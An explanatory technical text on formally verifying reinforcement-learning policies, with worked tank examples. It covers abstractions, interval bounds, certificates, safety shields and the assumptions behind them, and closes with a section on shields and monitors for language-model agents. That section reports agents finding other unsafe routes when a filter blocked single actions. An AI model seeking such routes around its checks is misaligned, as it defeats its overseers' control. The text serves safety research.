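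Error estimates that keep up with a changing policy were still a research goal in 2026. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that current estimates are conservative and often static because they assume fixed data or a fully explored state space. In his example, a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it was trained on data that doesn't include the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes estimating the error separately for each region and updating it as data arrives, so that a verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. The proposal is a research agenda, without an algorithm or experiments.

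## How is a trained neural policy checked with an abstraction?

Most neural policies, unlike those trained on cells, receive the exact state, so they may choose different actions for two states in the same cell. A program has to find where the action changes before it can draw the arrows for such a policy.

The program takes a trained network, a model of the environment, a set of possible starting states and a set of failure states, and must find an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps that holds for every starting state. For a single starting state, it could follow every possible run, as long as each step has only a few random outcomes. With two outcomes per step, seven steps give at most 128 runs. It can't do this for every state in a range of starting positions, because the range contains infinitely many.

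Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into boxes, each with a lower and an upper limit for every state variable. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, checks networks that always choose the same action in the same state. The environment's dynamics must be known and deterministic, and the randomness comes from faults in carrying out the action. In the experiments, the machine carried out each action twice with probability 0.2 ("sticky" actions).

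### From boxes to an MDP

MOSAIC begins with boxes that cover all the starting states and processes each box as follows:

1. It splits the box into pieces until the network takes a single action throughout each piece.
2. For each piece and each possible outcome of the fault, it computes a new box that contains every state to which the piece can lead.
3. It repeats the procedure for the new boxes, up to k steps ahead. A box with even one failure state in it counts as a failure, and the program does not continue from there.

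The boxes form a finite MDP in which the choices are between pieces, because the abstraction does not record which piece contains the real state. The agent makes none of these choices, since the network has already fixed the action for each piece. As in the safety game, the program assumes that an opponent makes the worst choice.

Let p̂ₖ(B) be the resulting probability of failure within k steps from box B. It is 1 if B contains a failure state. Otherwise p̂₀(B) = 0, and for k > 0

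p̂ₖ(B) = max over pieces j of Σ f(w) · p̂ₖ₋₁(B(j, w)), with the sum over the fault's outcomes w.

Here f(w) is the probability of outcome w for the action taken in piece j, and B(j, w) is the box that piece j leads to when w occurs.

### One step by hand

Suppose the level x in a tank must stay at least 1 and below 5. "On" raises it by exactly 1.3, "off" lowers it by exactly 1.3, and both actions are sticky with probability 0.2. A tiny network with two hidden neurons controls the tank:

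h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 4)

d = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, is a common way to make a network nonlinear. The network chooses "on" if d is at least 0 and "off" otherwise. For levels of 2 or more, d equals 3 − x, so the network switches to "off" above level 3. A large network has no such simple formula, so the program calculates limits on each neuron's value, one layer after another.

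| Levels | h₁ | h₂ | d | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 2.6] | [1, 1.6] | [0, 1.2] | [−0.2, 1.6] | Undecided |
| [2, 2.3] | [1, 1.3] | [0, 0.6] | [0.4, 1.3] | On |
| [2.3, 2.6] | [1.3, 1.6] | [0.6, 1.2] | [0.1, 1] | On |

The network chooses "on" throughout the box, but the first row does not prove this. The limit of −0.2 combines the value of h₁ at level 2 with the value of h₂ at level 2.6, and no single level produces both. Halving the box reduces this error enough to prove that the network chooses "on" in each half.

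From the lower half, a single rise leads to [3.3, 3.6] and a double rise to [4.6, 4.9], so no failure is possible in one step. From the upper half, a double rise leads to [4.9, 5.2], which counts as a failure because it contains levels of 5 and above. The opponent picks the upper half, so the bound for the whole starting box is 0.2.

That is the true risk for levels from 2.4 upwards, but levels below 2.4 are safe for one step. MOSAIC refines the abstraction by splitting starting boxes whose bounds are too high and repeating the calculation. With the two halves as separate starting boxes, it proves that [2, 2.3] is safe for one step, and further splits extend the region proved safe towards 2.4. Over two steps, the bound for [2, 2.3] is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, because the network chooses "off" after a single rise, and a double drop then leads to [0.7, 1], which includes levels that are too low.

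Bacci and Parker bound each neuron with linear functions, which are tighter than these intervals, but they split pieces in the same way. Splitting stops at a minimum size. If the bounds still don't determine the action in a piece of that size, a sound abstraction has to include the outcomes of every action the network might take there.

### Why the bound holds

Let pₖ(s) be the true probability of failure within k steps from state s. The theorem behind MOSAIC is that pₖ(s) ≤ p̂ₖ(B) for every state s in B. The proof is by induction on k.

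For k = 0, the system has failed only if s is a failure state. In that case B contains a failure state, so both probabilities are 1. Otherwise p₀(s) = 0, and the inequality holds for any value of p̂₀(B).

Now suppose the inequality holds for k − 1 steps. If B contains a failure state, p̂ₖ(B) = 1 and there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise s lies in some piece j, where the network takes the same action as it does in s. If E(s, w) is the state that follows s under outcome w, then

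pₖ(s) = Σ f(w) · pₖ₋₁(E(s, w)) ≤ Σ f(w) · p̂ₖ₋₁(B(j, w)) ≤ p̂ₖ(B).

The first inequality follows from the assumption for k − 1 steps, because E(s, w) lies in the box B(j, w). The second holds because p̂ₖ(B) is the maximum over all pieces, and j is one of them.

### Seven steps of cart-pole

Bacci and Parker checked policies for a pendulum, which has two state variables, and for the cart-pole, which has four. Each network had three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the longest horizon they managed was seven steps. The pendulum's abstraction had up to about 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. The cart-pole's had up to about 75,000. The computations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart-pole.

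The bound on the failure probability was zero for part of the pendulum's starting region, and refinement enlarged this part. Large parts of the cart-pole's starting region had bounds close to zero. But the cart-pole check covered only seven steps, which last 0.14 seconds in the standard cart-pole, so a policy that always drops the pole after one second could pass. The training episodes ran for up to 1,000 steps.

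### Policies that choose at random

Many learning algorithms produce policies that give each action a probability. These probabilities usually vary between states, so splitting a box can't produce pieces in which the policy is constant. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore computes a lower and an upper limit for each action's probability in each piece, which makes the abstraction an interval MDP. The opponent now picks both the piece and the probabilities within the limits. A theorem like the one above shows that the result is still an upper bound on the true risk.

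The network gives each action i a score zᵢ, and the policy picks action j with probability

exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵢ), with the sum over all actions i.

The program first finds the highest and lowest score of each action in the piece. It does this by mixed-integer programming, with a whole-number variable for each ReLU neuron that is 0 if the neuron is active and 1 if its output is zero. Unlike interval arithmetic, this method keeps track of how the neurons depend on each other. For an action's highest probability, the program combines its own highest score with the lowest scores of the others. (The published formula uses 1 minus those lowest scores. This is apparently a slip, since it does not always give a valid bound.)

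For example, suppose the score for "on" is between 1 and 2 and the score for "off" is between 0 and 1. The probability of "on" is then at most e²/(e² + e⁰), or 0.88, and at least e/(e + e), or 0.5. This is a spread of 0.38, so if the user allows at most 0.33, the program splits the piece. To save time, the program first samples 1,000 states in the piece. If the probabilities at those states already differ too much, it splits the piece without solving the integer programs.

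Bacci and Parker also replace boxes with polyhedra whose sides face in directions from a fixed set. One simple kind, the octagon, bounds the sums and differences of pairs of variables as well as the variables themselves. It can fit slanted sets, such as the parallelogram of states that a falling ball reaches from a rectangular cell.

The table gives results for networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. "Reuse" means the program replaces a new abstract state with a larger one it has already explored.

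| Task | Steps | Shape | Reuse | Bound on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangle | Yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagon | Yes | 0 | 33 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangle | No | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagon | No | 0 | 111 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangle | No | 0.040 | 176 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagon | No | 0.031 | 152 min |
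| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangle | No | 0.057 | 69 min |

All four rows for the ball concern the same starting region. The analysis with octagons proves that the policy cannot fail from there within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 comes entirely from the abstraction. More general shapes did not always help: in cruise control with reuse, polyhedra with specially chosen directions gave a bound of 0.47, compared with 0.078 for octagons. Bacci and Parker suspect that these polyhedra grouped large areas together until they overlapped the unsafe region.

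### How boxes outgrow the real states

Suppose action a moves a system from state x to x + a, and the policy chooses a = −0.5x. The state then halves at every step. If x starts in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 0.5] for the action and [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. The second interval is too wide because interval arithmetic also pairs x = 1 with a = 0.5, although the policy would choose −0.5 there. The same error recurs at every step.

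| Step | Real states | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| 5 | [−0.03, 0.03] | [−7.6, 7.6] |
| 10 | [−0.001, 0.001] | [−58, 58] |

If the system fails when x leaves [−5, 5], the interval contains failure states from the fourth step on. The bound on the failure probability then jumps from 0 to 1, though the real system becomes safer with every step.

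One remedy is to split the region into smaller pieces. With twenty pieces of width 0.1, the computed range after one step is [−0.55, 0.55], which is close to the true range. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for any grid.

Another remedy is to track where the uncertainty came from. If the starting state is z, the action is −0.5z and the next state is exactly 0.5z. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) represents each set by a linear function of this kind, plus an interval that covers the linear function's error. On a drone model, an earlier tool that uses plain intervals returned sets of infinite size in up to 95% of cases. The new tool ran about as fast and gave much tighter sets.

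Their largest test involved six drones linked by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. The computation took about 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor. In the position variables, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations. Longer horizons remain difficult. For a single drone with a neural controller, at up to five times the usual horizon, 42% of the runs ended in infinite sets without splitting, and 24% did with it.

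A certificate removes the need to follow the system step by step. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train a second network, V, alongside the policy. V must be nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 in every starting state, and at least some number λ in every unsafe state. Its expected value must fall at every step until the system reaches its target or an unsafe state, so the average of V over all runs never exceeds 1. If runs become unsafe with probability q, those runs alone contribute at least qλ to the average, so q is at most 1/λ. With λ = 20, the risk is at most 5%, however long the run lasts.

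For this argument, a program only has to check one step, so errors don't accumulate, but the check must cover the whole relevant part of the state space. As *VeRecycle* (2025) describes, current methods check each cell with interval bounds and split any cell where the result is inconclusive. The number of cells again limits how many dimensions the state space can have. The dynamics must also be known.

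### Training a policy that is easier to certify

How much the boxes grow depends on the policy as well as the method of calculation, because a network that reacts sharply to small input changes produces wide intervals. CAROL, the method of Yang and colleagues whose interval calculation appeared in the first section, uses this dependence during training. It certifies a lower bound on reward when an adversary can slightly shift each observation. This is not a bound on the failure probability unless the reward is designed to express one.

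CAROL repeats four steps:

1. It trains a neural model of the environment on real data.
2. It simulates the policy in this model and records the ordinary reward, R°.
3. It repeats the simulation with intervals that cover everything the adversary could do, which gives a lowest possible reward, R_min.
4. It adjusts the policy to raise the ordinary reward, with a penalty if R° − R_min is larger than the user allows.

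The penalty works because the interval calculation is differentiable, so the learning algorithm can compute how each weight in the policy affects R_min. Yang and colleagues train with intervals over a single step, which is fast. They compute the final certificate with CROWN, which is slower but gives tighter bounds.

In tests on four simulated robots, CAROL's policies had higher certified rewards than policies from other methods, including two designed to resist such attacks. However, the bound was no longer useful at 10 steps for the four-legged Ant and at 20 steps for HalfCheetah, while full episodes last 1,000 steps. The certificates also allowed observation errors of only 1/255, compared with 0.05 to 0.075 in training.

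Certification did not greatly reduce reward under actual attacks. For Ant, the average reward with CAROL fell from 5,697 to 5,362 when an attacker shifted the observations, whereas the underlying algorithm's reward without CAROL fell from 4,052 to 406. For Walker2d, one of the other robust methods did better than CAROL.

#### From the learned model to the real robot

The interval calculation is a proof about the learned model. To carry it over to the real environment, CAROL widens every predicted state by ε, a limit on the model's error. The model may exceed this limit with probability δ_E at each step. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real expected reward R under the worst adversary satisfies

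R ≥ R̂ − √(Var / (δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ) · C.

R̂ is the average of R_min over N simulated runs of T steps, and Var is the variance of R_min. The first deduction allows for the limited number of runs. With N = 25, as in the experiments, and δ = 0.05, it is 0.89 standard deviations of R_min.

The second deduction allows for the model's error and grows quickly with the horizon. With δ_E = 0.1, as in the experiments, the factor in front of C is 0.65 for 10 steps and 0.88 for 20. C grows too, because an error in one step changes the policy's next action and so the next state. If each step can double an error, C is more than a thousand times its base value at 10 steps and more than a million times at 20.

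The certified rewards in the experiments are values of R̂ without either deduction, so they are bounds for the widened model. The theorem's bound for the robot is much weaker. The theorem also assumes that the error limit holds for every state and action, but Yang and colleagues measured the error only on recorded steps that they had held back from training. If the robot enters states unlike any in the recordings, the error may exceed the limit far more often than one step in ten.

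#### Longer proofs for safety

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, apply the same idea to safety. They train the policy until a program can prove it safe for one step, then for two, and so on. Starting regions that come close to failure stay in the training data so that later training doesn't undo earlier proofs. To save memory, the program computes the reachable set for the first few steps and uses it as the starting box for the next few. If the program cannot prove one policy safe for every start, they train more policies for the remaining regions.

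| Task | State variables | Steps proved safe | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in space | 12 | 15 | 4 |

In lane following, the verified policy earned a reward of 214, compared with 383 for the best of the others. In the remaining tasks, the loss of reward was small or zero. All the policies also stayed safe for 500 steps from ten million sampled starting states, but only these tests support their safety beyond the proved horizon. The proofs apply to neural networks that approximate the vehicles' dynamics, and unlike CAROL, the method does not account for the error of this approximation.

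### What the tools of 2026 check

Most available tools check a single decision. They determine whether the network could choose an unsafe action for any observation in a given set, but they don't model what happens after that action. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call these tools the most mature. For checks over many steps, they find that scalability is the main bottleneck and that no standard benchmarks exist. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that correct and useful abstractions of the environment are difficult to build.

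A good result on single decisions does not guarantee safe runs. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept their networks small so that they could compute every action a robot might choose under a given sensor error. They measured the share of tested states in which all these actions would keep the robot a safe distance from obstacles. Their policy scored 99.1% and reached its goal in 98.3% of runs. TD3, a standard algorithm without safety constraints, scored 98.4% but collided in 15% of its runs, while a constrained algorithm with a lower score, 97.4%, collided in only 4%.

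The networks in the many-step results are also small by current standards. Shen and Chou compared the speed of their tool on a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to enclose because their attention layers, unlike ReLU networks, are not piecewise linear. Marzari and colleagues explain that policies with memory pose a different problem because the program must also enclose the network's internal state. A box of internal states can include many that no real history would produce, so a failure found from one of these may be spurious.

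## Which assumptions does a guarantee rest on, and what happens when they fail?

A proof about an abstraction applies to a real machine only if the machine matches the model and the agent reads the machine's state correctly. No calculation on the model can check either condition. The assumptions in this section remain even when the engineer has avoided the errors covered in earlier sections: transitions that sampling misses, variables left out of the model and statistical errors in learned probabilities.

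### The machine still behaves like the model

In the tank example, the level must stay at least 1 and below 5. The shield with cells of width 0.2 allows "on" below 3.8, because the pump in the model raises the level by at most 1.2. If a technician installs a stronger pump that raises the level by 1.0 to 1.5, the shield still allows "on" at level 3.7, where any rise of 1.3 or more breaks the upper limit. If all rises are equally likely, this happens 40% of the time. The proof is still correct for the original pump, but the abstraction lacks the arrows from [3.6, 3.8) to the cells above 5 that the new pump makes possible.

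Some mismatches do no harm. A weaker pump that raises the level by 0.5 to 0.8 also contradicts the model, but it cannot raise a level below 3.8 to 5. A learned model does not protect against the stronger pump, because its 95% confidence applies only to the machine that produced the samples.

The engineer can prepare for a change of pump by modelling "on" as a rise of 0.8 to 1.5, which covers both the original pump and the stronger one. With the same cells, the shield then allows "on" only below 3.4. The region where the agent has a choice shrinks from [2.2, 3.8) to [2.2, 3.4), even if nobody replaces the original pump.

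*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a way to recover some of this freedom by treating uncertain quantities as unknown parameters with bounds. The method works on differential equations instead of cells. For example, a train's acceleration could be θu + φ, where u is the controller's command and θ and φ are unknown. The proof covers every value within the bounds. As the agent gathers data, it narrows the bounds by statistical inference, which can only make the shield more permissive. In the tank, such a shield could start with a largest rise of 1.5 and lower it to 1.2 after enough measurements. If the technician then installed the stronger pump, the shield would be unsound again.

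A program can also compare every real step with the arrows in the model. If "on" takes the tank from 2.1 to 3.5, no arrow matches the step, and the program can stop the agent while the level is still safe. This check helps only if the first unexpected step doesn't overflow the tank.

### The sensor reading is right

Suppose the tank's sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1. When it reads 2.2, the true level may be 2.1. The shield looks up the cell [2.2, 2.4) and allows "off", which lowers the level by between 0.8 and 1.2. From 2.1, any drop of more than 1.1 takes the level below 1, which happens a quarter of the time if all drops in that range are equally likely.

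The shield can fix this by allowing an action only if it is safe in every cell compatible with the reading. The true cell is always one of these, so the original proof applies again. The agent can now choose "off" only when the reading is at least 2.3 and "on" only when it is below 3.7, so it has slightly less choice at each end.

A larger sensor error can leave the agent with no allowed action. If the sensor can be wrong by 1, a reading of 3.0 means the true level could be anywhere from 2.0 to 4.0. "Off" is unsafe at the lower end of this range and "on" is unsafe at the upper end, so the shield blocks both, even though every level in the range has a safe action.

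Cameras rarely come with a fixed error limit, so *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical one. The network that processes the camera images returns a set of possible states instead of one. Conformal prediction uses labelled images to make these sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

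The experiment used a simulated wheeled robot in place of an aeroplane following the centreline of a taxiway. The abstraction had 15 safe states, made from five ranges of distance from the centreline and three ranges of heading. Raising the probability from 95% to 99.5% made failures rarer, but the larger sets more often left the robot with no allowed action. The robot completed more runs at 95% than one whose shield treated the camera's reading as correct, but fewer at the higher settings.

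A stuck robot needs a fallback, such as stopping or calling an operator. Stopping may be harmless on a taxiway, but an aircraft can't stop in the air.

Scarbro and colleagues' guarantee applies only when perception is perfect. If the shield limits the risk of each action to λ, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards, and the agent never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is 96%. They leave a guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the shield changes where the robot goes, and therefore which images it receives, so the labelled images may no longer be representative.

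### The agent can distinguish the states that matter

Even a perfect sensor may show only part of the state. Suppose the tank has the second outlet from the earlier example, but the outlet now stays open or closed for the whole run, and no sensor shows which. "Off" lowers the level by 0.8 to 1.2 if the outlet is closed and by 1.8 to 2.2 if it is open. At level 2.5 the shield has to block "off", because the outlet may be open. At level 3.3 "off" is safe in both cases, and the size of the drop then shows whether the outlet is open. If the level falls by about 1, the outlet is closed, and the shield can allow "off" from 2.2 upwards for the rest of the run.

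Carr, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compute shields of this kind by keeping track of the set B of all states in which the system might be. After action a and observation z, the new set is

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for at least one s in B, and s′ can produce z }.

The safety game is then played on these sets instead of on single states, and a set is unsafe if it contains an unsafe state. This game can be very large, since 20 states already have more than a million non-empty subsets.

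The calculation uses only the graph of possible transitions and observations, so the modeller doesn't need the probabilities. If the shield only has to avoid certain states, the graph may contain extra transitions but must include every real one. One sentence in the paper reverses this condition, but the formal definition is right. If the shield must also keep the goal reachable with probability 1, the graph has to be exact, because an extra transition could make a dead end appear to lead to the goal.

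Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six grid tasks with hidden information, such as evading a faster robot with a limited field of view. The table shows violations, averaged over the tasks, for agents trained for 5,000 episodes.

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
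| Phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Phasing out the shield let the agent learn to avoid most of the actions the shield had blocked, but only the permanent shield prevented every violation. Giving the agent the set of possible states without a shield helped it learn but did not make it safe.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) handles larger models by dividing the state space into parts, such as the quadrants of a grid. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so its shield can block a dangerous exit. The combined shield allows an action only if every part's shield allows it. The paper proves that the agent never enters a forbidden state if the parts together cover all states and all possible starting states.

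In one task with 9,690 states, the method took 450 seconds, compared with 1,861 for the undivided computation. In a version with 49,235 states, the method took 4,601 seconds, while the undivided computation had not finished after 100,000. The paper claims an improvement of two orders of magnitude in size, but among the models whose full size it lists, the largest solved without division had 10,368 states, so the improvement is about fivefold.

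The 2025 paper also warns that a shielded agent may violate the requirement if the model's graph differs from the real one. For example, a robot's map may lack a door through which a second robot can enter. The set of possible states then leaves out every state in which the second robot has come through that door, so the shield may allow the first robot to move into its path.

### Weighing the possible states

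A set of possible states doesn't distinguish likely states from unlikely ones. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) keeps the probabilities. It assumes known dynamics and a finite model, and uses labelled data to put an interval around the probability of each reading in each true state. These intervals don't depend on how often the agent visits a state, which avoids the difficulty with representative images. But they rely on the camera working as it did when the engineer collected the data, so fog could invalidate them.

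Their worked example has two states. Before a reading, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The reading occurs with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest probability of state 1 after the reading is

0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it when the required probability β is 0.5 but blocks it when β is 0.6. In larger models, the exact range of probabilities becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield uses an overapproximation.

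If a safe action keeps the system safe for one step with probability at least p, the system is guaranteed to stay safe for H steps with probability at least (βp)ᴴ, with the same confidence as the intervals. Even with p = 1, as in the experiments, β = 0.95 guarantees only a 36% probability of staying safe for 20 steps. Raising that to 95% would require a β of about 0.9974.

The table shows results from 200 simulated runs per shield, at the setting with the fewest failures. TaxiNet is a taxiway task with 16 states, and Obstacle is a grid with 50 states but only three different observations.

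| Task | What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| TaxiNet | History, point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | History, intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle | History, point estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle | History, intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Using intervals lowered the failure rate in both tasks, but in Obstacle four runs in five got stuck with no allowed action. The shield based on sets of possible states found no safe strategy in TaxiNet and blocked almost every run at the start. In Obstacle, 98% to 99% of its runs got stuck. In a cart-pole model whose readings nearly identified the state, 97% to 99% of runs finished safely with every shield.

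The interval method was too slow for the cart-pole model, which had 82 states, and for a fourth task with 344 states. The cart-pole model divided each variable into only three ranges. Scarbro and Mangal prove safety for finite models like these. They leave the additional error from dividing up a continuous system to a separate analysis.

### The unsafe label covers the harm

A shield's guarantee assumes that the model marks every unsafe state as unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision", but it offers no protection from a harmful state that the model marks as harmless.

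If the rim of the tank is actually at 4.8, a level of 4.9 floods the floor, but the shield allows it because the stated limit is 5. A million simulated runs would show no violations, because the simulator uses the same limit to count them. Someone has to compare the limit with the real tank. Lowering the limit in the model to 4.8 would protect against an error of this size, but the shield would again permit fewer actions.

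A label may also leave out a kind of harm. The tank's requirement covers only the water level, so a shield that enforces it perfectly may still let the agent heat the water until it scalds someone, however precise the cells are.

### Nothing goes wrong between two decisions

The models used for shielding usually describe the system only at the moments when the agent chooses an action. Suppose a robot moves at up to 2 metres per second and chooses an action every half second. It can be 40 centimetres in front of a thin post at one decision and 50 centimetres past it at the next. Both positions are safe, so even a model whose transitions are all correct shows no danger, although the robot hits the post between the two decisions.

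Reachability tools can close this gap if the engineer has them check for unsafe states in every set they compute during the period, not just the last one.

A safety margin is simpler. If the robot moves at a speed of at most v and chooses an action every T seconds, it is never more than T/2 seconds from the nearest decision, so it is always within vT/2 of a position the shield has checked. Here vT/2 is 0.5 metres, so the robot cannot touch the post between decisions if every checked position is more than 0.5 metres from it. Deciding every 0.1 seconds would reduce the margin to 0.1 metres, but the robot would have to choose actions five times as often.

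### A safe agent may achieve nothing

In one of the six tasks used by Carr and colleagues, an agent must cross a grid without coming too close to patrolling robots. It earns 1,000 points at the goal, loses 1,000 if a robot catches it and loses 1 for every step. One agent learned to stay in a corner that the robots never reach. It scored −100 on average, while the best possible average was 991. Staying in the corner is safe, so no shield against collisions would block it.

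A shield can keep a goal reachable by blocking dead ends, such as a drone flying for so long that its remaining battery can't get it to its destination, but this doesn't ensure that the agent goes there. In the task with the faster robot, an agent that chose randomly among the actions allowed by such a shield reached the goal in only 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% without a shield.

Carr and colleagues prove that a fair agent under this kind of shield eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. An agent is fair if, in any situation it meets infinitely often, it tries every allowed action infinitely often. An agent that always has some chance of picking each allowed action is fair, but a trained policy that always makes the same choice in a given situation may not be. The theorem puts no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the goal.

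Adding a deadline turns reaching the goal into a safety property, which a shield can enforce if the model counts the remaining steps. The agent can then wander until only one safe way of arriving on time remains, which the shield forces it to take. For a deadline of 100 steps, the counter multiplies the number of abstract states by about 100. The agent must also be able to meet the deadline whatever the environment does, which may be impossible if another robot can block the only door.

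### Agents built on language models

Agents built on large language models can send messages, run programs and operate other software. A safety game needs a finite set of abstract actions and every possible result of each. Both can be specified for a narrow task. Suppose an agent in a customer-service system must verify a customer's identity before opening their account. The abstraction then needs only two yes-or-no facts, "identity verified" and "account opened", and a shield can block the account-opening tool until the first is true.

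The proof holds only if the agent has no other way to open an account. If it can also run commands that read the customer database directly, the abstraction is missing an arrow. Including everything a general command might do would require an arrow from almost every state to the unsafe ones, and the shield would then block nearly all commands. Restricting the agent to a few well-understood tools makes a useful proof possible but also makes the setting less open-ended.

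The monitor of Wang, Wei and colleagues uses yes-or-no facts chosen by experts as its abstraction. Their statistical analysis concerns how accurate the learned transition probabilities are, so it does not prove that every run is safe.

The choice of facts matters as much for this monitor as the choice of cells does for the tank. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the facts cover only the stove and the agent's location, absences of one minute and nine minutes belong to the same abstract state, so the monitor cannot distinguish them. Adding facts about elapsed time fixes this, but each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible combinations, and 20 such facts allow about a million. The probabilities also describe the agent that produced the recordings, so replacing its language model can invalidate them, much as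 a new pump invalidates the tank's shield.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour for such agents. It found no system that formally guarantees safety for a whole task. Runtime monitoring was the most mature approach, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons.

Writing the requirement down correctly is already very hard. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations of ordinary English descriptions into a formal planning language had the right meaning. As with a wrong label, a checker given a wrong translation can correctly prove a requirement that nobody intended.

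Blocking single actions was not enough either. In one study of agents that make transactions with software tools, a filter stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. A shield from a safety game would also block actions that leave only unsafe continuations, but it needs a model of where each action can lead, which nobody has for most tasks of this kind. Dantas and colleagues rate seven of their nine main findings at the lowest level of certainty because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains, so these percentages may change considerably with more studies.
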